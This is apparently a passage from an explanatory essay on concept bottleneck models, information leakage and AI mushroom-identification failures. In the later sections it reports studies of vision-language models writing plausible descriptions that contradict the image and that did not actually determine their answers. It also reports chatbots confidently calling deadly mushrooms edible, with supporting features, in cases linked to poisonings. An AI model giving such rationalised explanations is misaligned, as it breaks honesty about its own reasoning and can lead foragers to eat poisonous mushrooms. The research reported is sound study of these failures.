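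Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that a user cannot cleanly correct one feature if the side channel also carries information about it. In the earlier formula for a deadly *Amanita*, correcting the volva and the spore print raised the log-odds to 3.8, a probability of 98%. Suppose a side channel had learned to subtract 5 whenever the mushroom stands in grass. The same two corrections would then leave the log-odds at −1.2, a probability of 23%, so the app would still favour the harmless answer even though the forager had entered two strong signs of a death cap.

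Debot and Marra propose a way to measure this dependence. They replace the side channel's output with a fixed value that has nothing to do with the photograph, and count how often the label stays the same. The resulting Sidechannel Independence Score is

SIS = *P*(label with side channel = label without it).

If 600 of 1,000 labels stay the same, the score is 60%. By the paper's formula, the true score is then within about 4.3 points of 60% with 95% confidence. The paper prints a range of two points either way, which is too narrow. An app could run the same test on each photograph and warn the user when the two labels differ.

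Their tests used celebrity portraits and the digit-adding task. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when the named concepts were enough. Penalising this reliance barely reduced accuracy on the portraits, where the best model with a linear predictor scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. With the penalty, features such as grey hair replaced many of the unnamed numbers among the model's largest weights for predicting whether a celebrity looks young. The baseline was the same ResNet-18-based model without the penalty, not a current opaque classifier. The 0.19-point loss on portraits is also weak evidence about mushrooms, where the missing feature may be the one needed to identify them.

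### Newer networks and smaller gaps

Tapli and colleagues compared CBMs with opaque classifiers on ImageNet100, which has 100 categories of everyday objects and animals, and Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene. A language model wrote the concept lists. Each opaque baseline was a linear classifier applied directly to the output of the same image network the CBM used. The researchers also trained the CBM to imitate the opaque classifier's scores. This technique, called distillation, keeps the concept list and adds no side channel.

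| Dataset | Image network | Opaque | CBM | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 (2015) | 91.3% | 85.5% | 5.8 |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 (2015) | 47.3% | 35.4% | 11.9 |
| ImageNet100 | Perception Encoder (2025) | 96.6% | 96.1% | 0.4 |

Without distillation, the first two gaps were 9.0 and 13.7 points. The loss is very small in the last row, the only one with a fairly recent baseline. Part of the improvement came from a different vision-language model. With it, even the old ResNet-50 came within 1.2 points of its baseline on ImageNet100, so poor scoring of the features caused some of the original gap.

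Another comparison by Tapli and colleagues suggests that a stricter bottleneck lowers accuracy more. Many recent CBMs use one linear step from the image network to the concepts and another from the concepts to the label. Two consecutive linear steps can be merged into one, so the concepts need not restrict the answer. Such a model scored 88.0% on ImageNet100 with ResNet-50. Adding a nonlinear step, so that the choice of concepts mattered, reduced the score to 82.3%. Distillation then recovered about three points, though they say distilled models still need to be checked for hidden information in their concept values.

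Stammer and colleagues, whose method finds concepts automatically and names them afterwards, report an average accuracy loss of only 0.4 points across six image datasets, with models that used 145 concepts on average. Their baseline was a small opaque network on top of a 2024 image model, so it was fairly recent but not the best classifier available for each dataset. On skin lesions, the only medical images, the model came within two points of a baseline that the researchers describe as weak. A fairly small set of concepts can therefore hold most of the information a classifier uses, but the features in a field guide or a medical textbook might not do as well, because the method could use any concepts that worked.

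None of these figures counts dangerous mistakes separately, so a CBM whose average accuracy is close to an opaque model's could still make more of them.

### A tissue map before the referral

Doctors at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and researchers at the AI company DeepMind built a medical system with a different kind of intermediate stage. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*. The system reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina. One neural network turns the scan into several possible tissue maps, and another estimates the probability of each diagnosis and referral decision from these maps. The editorial *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment* explains that the system recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral,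 or observation, based on the most urgent diagnosis it finds.

De Fauw and colleagues report results that match or exceed those of experts. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Breakthrough in AI technology to improve care for patients* puts the accuracy of the referral decisions at 94% across more than 50 eye diseases. A system with an inspectable stage can therefore perform at expert level on a serious medical task. This does not prove that the stage leaves accuracy unreduced, since a one-step network might match experts too.

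A tissue map probably loses less than a list of yes-or-no features, because it keeps the shape, size and position of what it shows. A doctor can compare it with the scan and see whether the network has marked fluid where there is none. But the second network, which turns the map into a referral, is opaque, so she cannot follow that step as she could follow a weighted sum. De Fauw and colleagues also found that the map let them adapt the system to another type of scanner much more quickly, which makes sense if a new scanner changes how the scan looks but not what the tissue map means.

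*iERM*, a later system, provides the more direct comparison. It grades the severity of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar-like tissue on the retina, from the same kind of scan, and it also outlines the relevant structures before assigning a grade. It graded more accurately than a conventional one-step classifier on both the researchers' own data and two outside datasets. The one-step classifier was ResNet-34, another design from about 2015, so a current opaque network might close the gap. As with the knees, experts had chosen an intermediate stage that closely matches how they grade the disease.

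The Moorfields system later went into a larger study. *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, by Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, describes HERMES, a randomised trial of a service that lets high-street optometrists send scans to hospital specialists online. Alongside the trial, an observational study compared the AI's diagnoses and referral decisions with those of human assessors. The trial randomised access to the online service, not the AI, so the design cannot show whether using the AI, or letting doctors see its tissue maps, improves patient outcomes.

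### Labels and coverage

Besides any loss of accuracy, naming features requires a lot of labelling. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, say that the enormous human effort of labelling every concept limits how far these models can grow. The bird collection has 11,788 photographs and 312 original features, which makes about 3.7 million labels. At five seconds each, one person would need about 5,100 hours.

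Koh and colleagues suggest that labeling features could lower the total cost of medical data if it reduces the number of scans a model needs, as it did for the knees. A doctor who is already looking at a scan can add a few labels fairly cheaply, whereas a new scan may require an invasive or expensive procedure. The saving is smaller for mushrooms, because photographs are cheap, while a spore print takes hours and can't be made from an old photograph.

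The species tests described here are also small. The bird dataset covers 200 species and the largest flower dataset 102 kinds, while the wildlife classifier SpeciesNet covers about 2,000. A complete list of features has to separate every pair of species, which means 19,900 pairs for 200 species and almost two million for 2,000. Most pairs differ in many ways, so the list doesn't have to grow a hundredfold, but each added species may look so much like another that only a new feature can separate them, and an expert then has to label that feature too.

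## Do the displayed features really determine the answer?

The displayed features may not fully determine the answer, even though a CBM computes it from the concept values alone. A mushroom either has a volva or does not, but the model's value for that concept is a number with decimal places, and the decimals can leak other information about the photograph to the predictor. Every feature on the list can therefore be true while the list still gives the wrong idea of how the model reached its answer.

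### How a true correction can spoil the answer

Death caps and paddy straw mushrooms both have a volva. Suppose an encoder typically gives "volva" a value of 0.62 for a death cap and 0.81 for a paddy straw mushroom, perhaps because the second species has a darker sac that stands out better. An app that displays every value above 0.5 as "present" shows the same true statement for both. That statement can't separate the species, but the numbers can, and a predictor that learns from them might arrive at this formula:

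log-odds of a paddy straw mushroom = 20 × (volva − 0.715)

| | Value for "volva" | Log-odds | Probability of a paddy straw mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddy straw mushroom | 0.81 | 1.9 | 87% |
| Death cap | 0.62 | −1.9 | 13% |
| Death cap after the user confirms the volva | 1 | 5.7 | 99.7% |

The uncorrected model gets both species right. Then a forager digs up the death cap, finds the volva and changes its value from 0.62 to 1. Her correction is accurate, but the formula treats a higher value as evidence for the edible species, so the app now gives the death cap a 99.7% chance of being edible. Leakage may also explain why accurate corrections slightly increased the error in one of Koh and colleagues' knee models.

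A forager who makes no corrections gets the right name, but for a reason the app doesn't display. The difference between 0.62 and 0.81 might disappear with another camera or a muddy specimen, and she would see no warning on the screen.

### Digits that were never there

Researchers noticed the problem within a year of the first CBMs. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade the knee X-rays from a single concept each. Predictions based on the true value of one sign had errors of 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the sign. Jointly trained models with one concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten. The single concept value must therefore have carried information about the grade beyond the sign it was meant to represent. Models with separately trained parts did about as well as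 predictions based on the true sign, which suggested that joint training was the cause.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that separate training was not always enough. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and a predictor given only these true-or-false values could only guess. They trained the encoder first, without the odd and even labels, and then the predictor on the encoder's probabilities. The predictor was right 69% of the time.

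This happens because the probability that an image is a 4 depends on how closely it resembles a 4. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it may get a slightly higher probability, although both are close to zero. The predictor can learn which of these small differences go with odd digits. Any encoder that outputs a degree of confidence will pass on some information of this kind.

Leakage grows when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three features were present, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Someone who knew only the true values of those two features would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model did so 99.9% of the time, because its values for the two concepts also contained information about the third feature.

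*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how training the predictor on the encoder's probabilities makes the labels more accurate but corrupts the concepts and makes interventions less effective. The paper names an insufficient set of concepts as one cause of this problem.

### Why training permits leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces leakage to the training objective. Let *Zⱼ* be the number inside the model that represents the concept *Cⱼ*, and let *X* be the photograph. Training rewards a large *I*(*Zⱼ*; *Cⱼ*), the information the number carries about the concept. The objective does not limit *I*(*Zⱼ*; *X* | *Cⱼ*), the information the number carries about the photograph beyond the concept. In the worst case, the decimals of a single number could encode the entire photograph, and the number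 could still be above 0.5 exactly when a volva was present.

To measure how much this happens in practice, the researchers withheld some known features from the concept list and tested whether the model's values revealed them anyway. For a withheld feature *N*, they calculated

[*H*(*N* | *C*) − *H*(*N* | *C*, *Z*)] / *H*(*N*),

where *H* is uncertainty, *C* the true values of the listed concepts and *Z* the model's values. A result of 0% means that the model's values add nothing about the withheld feature to what the true concepts already reveal. The researchers also trained a version of the CBM with a penalty on *I*(*Zⱼ*; *X* | *Cⱼ*). The table gives the results for withheld features that help with the task, using the strongest penalty they tried:

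| Images | Leakage, opaque network | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, penalised CBM | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, penalised CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objects (MPI3D) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Simple objects (Shapes3D) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
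| Other animals (AwA2) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the three collections of photographs, the ordinary CBM leaked about as much as a network with no concepts at all. On the simple objects, it named almost every shape correctly from features that reveal little about shape, and most of that success disappeared when the leakage was removed. The figures for birds are uncertain (the margins of error for 3.8% and 2.4% overlap), and they may be low partly because the listed features already reveal most of the withheld ones, which leaves little to leak. The test also cannot detect leaked information about anything unlabelled, such as the background.

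Leakage also affected corrections. On some datasets, the ordinary CBM made more errors after a program had corrected several concepts, whereas corrections to the penalised models helped. On the animal photographs, where no model leaked much, corrections worked about equally well in all the models.

A low leakage score does not guarantee that the concepts determine the answer. *Measuring What Matters* measured leakage as how much more information each predicted concept gives about the label than its true value does. An ordinary CBM scored 0.052 and a model with concept embeddings scored 0.098. An "energy-based" model scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

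*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a test that is easier to interpret. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a truck might carry the labels of a frog, and retrained each model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. Their own model passed, but a label-free CBM still identified many images correctly because its predictor had access to the exact concept values.

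### Right names from meaningless concepts

In post-hoc and label-free CBMs, which build on an existing network, the concept values can leak and may not measure the features they are named after. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts in one such model with random strings of letters, such as "hboxpfschan", and then with vocabulary from an article on Roman law. Both versions still classified more than 85% of the ImageNet100 pictures correctly.

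Suppose, for example, that the original network summarises a photograph in two numbers, *u* and *v*, and the added layer computes "volva" as 2*u* + *v* and "ring" as *u* − *v*. The predictor can recover both original numbers, because *u* = (volva + ring)/3 and *v* = (volva − 2 × ring)/3. It can then classify the photograph exactly as the opaque network would, whatever the two values are called. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the same method works if there are enough concepts.

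Even with a nonlinear step to prevent this, using irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by only about 25 points. The model still classified more than half the pictures correctly, so the irrelevant concepts were carrying a lot of information.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared published methods with random concepts and found that the real concepts were only marginally more accurate for the same length of list. They use "faithful" in a narrower sense than usual, for a concept value that correctly measures the feature in its name. To test this directly, they used computer-generated pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every feature. Each model first classified the objects with the predictor it had learned. The researchers then swapped that predictor for a fixed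 rule that gives the right answer whenever the concept values mean what their names say:

| Source of the concept labels used in training | Accuracy with learned predictor | Accuracy with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| DINOv3, a vision-language model | 100% | 78% |
| CLIP, an older vision-language model | 99% | 54% |
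| True labels, very different pictures | 100% | 21% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

All six models are nearly perfect by the measure in the first column. But in the last model, the concept values matched their names so poorly that the fixed rule barely beat guessing, which would be right about 3% of the time. The learned predictor had learned to predict accurately from the wrong values, so a user who replaced them with the true ones would probably have made a correct answer wrong.

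Random labelling mistakes did little harm because they tend to cancel out during training, but mistakes that follow a pattern in the image do not. For example, a labelling program might report a boat whenever it detects water.

Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs and struggled with geometric shapes on a white background, so it would probably do much better than 4% on mushrooms. The experiment shows that a developer who reports only the accuracy of the final names has no evidence that the displayed features mean anything. It doesn't show how common failures like the one it found are.

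### Four cures and their costs

The simplest fix is to round each value to yes or no before the predictor receives it. Both 0.62 and 0.81 then become 1, and the predictor can no longer use the difference between them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* compares two models that pass on yes-or-no values with the ordinary CBM. The two models identified 75.5% and 73.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary CBM. The gap was larger on the everyday photographs, where they scored 68.9% and 62.3% against 73.8%. Rounding also hides uncertainty from the predictor, so a half-buried stem base that gets 0.51 for "volva" is treated the same as a sac in plain view.

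Nor does rounding always stop the leakage. Ten yes-or-no values can form 1,024 different patterns, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than they expected. (Sinha and Zhang credit them with finding that yes-or-no values leak more than probabilities, which is a misreading.)

Independent training also avoids the problem, because the predictor learns only from true feature values and so cannot learn what scores such as 0.62 and 0.81 stand for. Margeloiu and colleagues thought this might be the only training method that delivers what CBMs promise. However, it can reduce accuracy. In the original bird experiment, the independent model was about four points less accurate than the joint one, and the loss can be far larger when the list of features is short.

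A penalty on extra information, as in the table of five datasets, lets developers choose how much leakage to remove, and removing it may not always reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a similar penalty reduced leakage substantially, even after the researchers had discarded half the concepts, and that labels and concepts both became more accurate. This is compatible with the results in the table if a mild penalty mainly removes noise. In the five-dataset comparison, the weakest penalty also left bird accuracy intact, at 78.3%, but leakage fell only from 3.8% to 3.4%. Removing leaked information must reduce accuracy when that information is what separates two species.

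None of these three methods ensures that the encoder uses the right part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for individual bird concepts and found that "leg color" did not depend on the leg and that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, though they cautioned that such maps may be poorly suited to this purpose. Sinha and Zhang describe a study that provides more direct evidence. Researchers covered the part of the image that showed a feature, and the CBM still gave the feature a value.

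Developers can therefore tie each concept to an image region, for example by having an object detector find the volva first. A forager could then see whether the box on her screen contains a volva or a clump of grass. But the concept's value can still be wrong when the box is in the right place, and the detector in the experiment with geometric shapes produced the least faithful concepts. The method also excludes features that have no location in the picture, as Tapli and colleagues point out. For mushrooms, these would include smell and spore colour. The method may also reduce accuracy a lot, judging by how poorly the single-patch features in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues identified birds.

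### The case for tolerating leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. He argues that few people will want a model that relies only on an incomplete list of concepts. He instead aims for "benign leakage", in which the extra information makes up for what the list lacks, and the information about each listed concept stays in the part of the model that a correction replaces. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty when the model predicts the wrong label after a program has set every listed concept to its true value.

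He tested the idea on the bird model with 22 named features and 500 unnamed numbers, which was 26 points more accurate than an independent CBM with the same named features. This leaky model predicted the named features about as well as the independent one, and correcting them improved its answers. He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting points. He asks why people who consider the independent model interpretable should not say the same of the leaky one.

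This is a good reply to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. He is also right that a CBM without leakage cannot fully explain an answer if its list of features omits something important. But five large weights can matter less than 500 small ones combined. Given the difference in accuracy, the two models must have disagreed about at least a quarter of the birds, and the named features cannot explain those disagreements.

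A later paper, co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga, weakens the claim about corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that true corrections can do unlimited harm even when one of his two conditions holds exactly and the other is as close to exact as one likes. This can happen because a correction changes the named value but not the unnamed numbers. A predictor that has learned to compensate for the encoder's usual mistakes will keep compensating after the user has corrected them.

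His training method also accounts only for the case where a user corrects every feature, whereas real users correct a few and stop. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different lists of 50 features and had a program correct the features in 512 random orders. Models trained with his method did slightly better with all features corrected than with none, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss (the training measure of error) was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse reduced this share to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

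The increases in loss were small. The worst stage averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it, so a partial correction probably made little difference for most birds. However, these are averages over many photographs, and they do not show how often a true correction changed a right name to a wrong one, which is what matters when a mushroom could be a death cap.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include shortcuts, such as the background, but regards this as a problem of neural networks in general. Whether it matters to a forager depends on how she uses the displayed features. If the app shows "volva: absent" and she finds a volva, she has caught a mistake, which is just as useful with leakage as without it. If she checks every feature and finds them all correct, she may conclude that she can trust the name. With leakage, that conclusion doesn't follow, because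 the name may also depend on grass or lighting that she had no chance to check. Leakage therefore undermines reassurance more than warnings, which is dangerous because a reassured forager may eat the mushroom.

A leaky model could still be the better choice if thorough tests show that it mislabels fewer poisonous species as edible. In that case the tests justify trusting it, and the app should not present its list of features as the reason for its identification.

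### Chatbots that describe before they name

A forager can also send her photograph to a chatbot, which may describe the cap, gills and habitat before it names the mushroom. This description resembles a path through a key, but it may not have determined the name. The chatbot can use the photograph directly when it writes the answer, much as a CBM's predictor can use image information through a side channel. It may also have favoured "field mushroom" from the start and written "brown gills, no volva" to match.

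A model that describes the features before answering may still not base its answer on them. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) prompts the model to explain its answer first, mentioning only relevant objects, and then to give the answer in a second turn with the explanation still in view. The explanation can influence the answer in this order, but it doesn't have to.

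Researchers can test whether the written steps affect the answer by altering them and checking whether the answer changes. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) did this with models trained with a reward for including visual evidence in their reasoning alongside text. Corrupting the visual evidence left the answers almost unchanged, while altering the text changed them significantly. The researchers blame the reward, which the models received for including visual steps whether or not those steps were correct.

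By this measure, the words were partly faithful, since they helped to produce the answer. If the same holds for a chatbot that identifies mushrooms, changing "no volva" to "volva" in its description might well change the species it names. But the description can affect the name even if it isn't based on the photograph, and then a false statement about the volva leads to a wrong name, just as it does in an identification key.

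*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language models sometimes reached the right answer through descriptions that did not fit the image, and sometimes described the image correctly but answered wrongly. The researchers separated the steps that describe an image from those that draw conclusions, and had other vision-language models judge whether each description matched the picture. They checked this method against human judgements. When they had the tested models detect and rewrite their own false descriptions, such descriptions became rarer and the answers remained as accurate. A developer who tests only the final names would miss both the false descriptions and the reduction in them.

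*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) examined which parts of an image a model's internal attention was concentrated on as it wrote. In some failures, the model paid almost no attention to the relevant region. In others, it attended to the right region but described it incorrectly, as if a chatbot had focused on the base of a stem with a volva and still written "no volva". The researchers interpret the second kind as rationalisation, in which a plausible story overrides the visual evidence. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model has used, so this interpretation is less certain than the finding that the descriptions were false.

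These last three studies tested models older than today's chatbots, which may describe images more accurately. Better descriptions would help a forager who compares them with her specimen, but they would not prove that the chatbot used the features it described to choose the name.

A developer can make sure that the description matters by giving it to a second model that never receives the photograph, as Cagliyan and colleagues did with captions. The second model then has to name the species from the text. But a first model that has recognised the species could tend to use the phrases that field guides use for it, and the second model could learn to identify mushrooms from the choice of words. Leakage could therefore recur even in readable descriptions.

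## Can the deciding features be read from a photograph?

When an app misidentifies a mushroom, the software may have been unable to use what the photograph showed. Or the photograph may have lacked the feature that separates the mushroom from its lookalike, and then better software would not have helped. Opacity is to blame only if the user could have caught the mistake by seeing the app's reasons. Visible steps help most with these mistakes, while the others call for a better classifier or more evidence.

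### Tests of apps and chatbots

*A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) tested three phone apps on 78 specimens. The photographs had gone to the poisons centre and botanic gardens of the Australian state of Victoria in 2020 and 2021, and an expert mycologist confirmed the species. Three researchers tested each app separately. The table shows how often the apps gave the right name:

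| App | All specimens | Poisonous species | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The 95% confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's 49% runs from 0 to 100%. A sample of 78 would normally give an interval of about 38 to 60%, so the three researchers probably got very different results from the same app, and the ranking of the apps means little. The paper concludes that none of the apps, used alone, could rule out a poisonous mushroom.

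A larger test, published in *npj Science of Food* in 2026, covered 12 tools and more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*. The best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, and one tool identified a mushroom as an apple.

The company Quesma tested recent chatbot models on 1,040 photographs of 55 edible and poisonous species, taken from the Danish collection of Picek and colleagues. Each model had to return five Latin names, with the most likely first. In a separate test, the models answered an ordinary question about 360 photographs of poisonous species, and Quesma counted how often they asked for more evidence, such as a spore print or a picture of the underside. Some of the results were:

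| Model | First name right | Right name among five | Asks for evidence when right | Asks for evidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 85% | 32% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54% | 73% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 70% | 71% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 63% | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 47% | 31% | 96% |

These scores cannot be used to compare chatbots with the tools in the other two tests, because the species and photographs were different. Scores can also depend on which photographs the testers count. *Flora Incognita*, a plant app, makes no suggestion when its confidence is below 0.2, so *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* left 209 such images out of its accuracy figure for the app. Leaving them out is fair to people who use the app as intended, but it makes the figure hard to compare with one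 for software that always answers.

In an earlier round of the same test, Quesma also counted how often models mistook poisonous mushrooms for edible species. The most accurate models made this mistake with about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms, and one small model with more than a third. Death caps were correctly identified 46% of the time and mistaken for an edible species 17% of the time. The fool's funnel, a deadly white mushroom that grows in grass, was correctly identified 30% of the time and mistaken for an edible species, such as the field mushroom, 49% of the time.

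The 12% is not the risk of eating a mushroom that the model calls edible. That risk also depends on how many poisonous mushrooms the forager picks. Suppose 2% of hers are poisonous, and the model gives an edible name to 12% of those and to 90% of the edible ones. The chance that a mushroom with an edible name is poisonous is then

(0.02 × 0.12) / (0.02 × 0.12 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.27%,

or 27 times the 0.01% limit from the earlier example. To meet the limit with this model, fewer than about one in 1,300 of the mushrooms she picks could be poisonous. An experienced forager might manage that, but she has the least need of the software.

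### Weak software or missing evidence

The 12 tools in the *npj Science of Food* test worked from the same photographs. The best tool got about six in seven right, so most of the worst tool's failures must come from the tool itself rather than the photographs. Similarly, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly named twice as many mushrooms as Claude Sonnet 5 from identical pictures.

A snake app has a more basic problem than missing evidence if it cannot find the snake in a picture. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms*, a review of digital tools for snakebite, tested three AI identification apps on 24 photographs. One returned no result for any of them. Another identified two snakes correctly, detected no snake in five pictures, misidentified ten snakes as nonvenomous, and gave the wrong venomous species for the other seven.

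It is harder to say how many of the best tools' errors come from evidence missing from the photographs. Experts could name the mushrooms from the same photographs and then from the specimens, and the gap between their scores would show how much the photographs left out. None of these tests included that comparison, so it is unknown whether the best tool's score of about 86% is close to the highest its photographs allow.

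Indirect evidence suggests that accuracy depends a good deal on the photograph. The University of Leeds reports a test of six apps on 38 plants native to Ireland. The best app was 80 to 88% accurate, and the apps did better on photographs with flowers than on those with only leaves. With mushrooms, the Sentinel-Times reports, accuracy falls sharply when undergrowth hides part of the specimen, the light is poor, or the mushroom is still an unopened button or has been cleaned for cooking.

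Gemini 3.8 Flash put the wrong name first for 35% of the photographs, but in more than half of those cases it had narrowed 55 or more possibilities to five guesses that included the right name. Better software might identify the right name from the picture in some of these cases, but in others the forager may need to look at something the picture does not show.

### Poisonings after an AI identification

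In August 2026, the *People's Daily* health news service reported on a family of three from Wuhan who had picked mushrooms in the hills outside the city (*一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU*, 2026). The parents said they had years of experience, but to be safe they photographed the mushrooms and asked an AI whether they were poisonous. The AI gave no warning, and all three fell ill after eating them. The child went into intensive care and survived. Doctors at Zhongnan Hospital treated the child and one of them spoke about the case, so the poisoning itself is well established, although the headline describes a four-year-old girl and the text describes a nine-year-old boy.

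In November 2025, a man in his seventies in Japan gathered mushrooms that looked to him like shiitake or oyster mushrooms. According to SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025), he tried to show them to staff at a botanical garden, but nobody was available, so he sent a photograph to an AI. The AI also identified them as shiitake or oyster mushrooms, and he was poisoned after eating them.

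In both cases people used AI to confirm a judgement they had already made. A second opinion is most useful when it uses information the first one lacked, but a photograph usually contains less information than a person holding the mushroom can get by sight, touch and smell. Neither report describes the photographs in enough detail to show whether the AI missed a visible feature or the photographs lacked the evidence it needed.

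France has better figures, though they are older. Its poison centres recorded 1,923 mushroom poisonings in the second half of 2022, and The Connexion (2023) reports that apps were implicated in 30 of them, or 1.6%. The true number may be higher, since a poison centre learns about an app only if someone mentions it.

The autumn of 2026 was much worse. Service Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), a French government page, reports nearly 500 poisonings in September and more than 200 in the first weeks of October. It says poison centres found some cases in which an app's misidentification contributed to the confusion, but gives no number. In the Nouvelle-Aquitaine region, the Bordeaux poison centre recorded 211 cases in October, up from 74 a year earlier. In the headline of *Cueillette de champignons*, Leduc (2026) blames AI for this rise. The article reports that the centre's head, Magali Labadie,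 wants foragers to stop using apps to check what they have picked. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, more cautiously writes that French specialists "suspect" AI.

The suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has published a count of AI-related cases for 2026. Weather can also make mushrooms far more plentiful in some autumns than in others, which brings out more foragers. If apps were involved in 1.6% of the Bordeaux cases, as they were nationally in 2022, that would be about three of the 211. The share has probably grown, since many more people use AI now, but AI would have to account for 137 of the 211 cases, or about two-thirds, to explain the whole rise.

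Someone who doubts an identification can't test it safely by eating a little and waiting. Amatoxins, the poisons in death caps, usually cause no symptoms for eight to ten hours, according to *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026). Vomiting and diarrhoea follow for up to two days, and then the patient seems to recover while the liver damage gets worse. In the Wuhan case, the child seemed fairly well on reaching hospital, with one liver enzyme at one and a half times the normal level. By the next morning it was at ten times normal, and it later peaked at more than a hundred times normal.

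### What a photograph leaves out

Leduc lists several things a simple photograph does not capture, including smell, the firmness of the flesh, a buried volva and the exact shade of the gills. Spore colour belongs on the list too, because establishing it usually takes a spore print. More photographs would help with some of these features, but not with smell. The iNaturalist guide to Californian fungi, which Quesma cites, calls for at least three, showing the mushroom where it grows, the cap, and the stem with the gills.

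One of Quesma's examples shows how much a feature missing from a photograph can matter. The photograph is of a brown roll-rim, a deadly species, but the eight chatbot answers that Quesma prints are all edible species: five shiitake, two scaly sawgill and one shaggy parasol. A forager who consulted three chatbots might have got the same answer from all of them. A spore print would have counted against all eight answers, because the roll-rim's is brown and those of the three edible species are white or cream.

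Gemini 3.8 Flash identified poisonous mushrooms as shiitake without any warning and listed supporting features, such as a cracked brown cap and pale gills. Shiitake grow on wood, and these mushrooms seemed to be growing in soil, which the answer explained away by suggesting that dead wood was buried underneath. This was the only unqualified mistake of its sort in 3,240 answers about poisonous mushrooms, but the list of features made the wrong name more convincing without giving the forager any new evidence.

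The same point can be put in terms of information. Let *Y* be the species, *X* the photograph and *F* a list of features that software has worked out from the photograph. Then

*I*(*Y*; *F* | *X*) = 0,

because anything the list reveals about the species was already in the photograph. If *S* is the colour of a spore print, *I*(*Y*; *S* | *X*) can be well above zero. So if software returns "white spore print: 0.9" for a picture of a cap seen from above, that number is a guess based on what the mushroom looks like. It cannot count as a second piece of evidence for the name.

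A forager can still use a list of guessed features as a checklist, but the new evidence then comes from examining the mushroom herself. If an app shows "volva: absent" without a prompt to dig up the base of the stem, she has only a guess based on the photograph.

### Asking for the missing feature

A user cannot get past a key's couplet about spore colour without answering it. A developer can make a concept bottleneck model work the same way by leaving the value for spore colour empty until the forager enters one. Chatbot answers can also include a request for more evidence. In Quesma's figures, GPT-6 Astra's answers included one every time its guess was wrong, but also 88% of the time when it was right, so a request is little help in judging whether the name is correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to name the exact species in about one in seven of the answers it gave without a request, so the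 lack of a request doesn't guarantee a correct name either.

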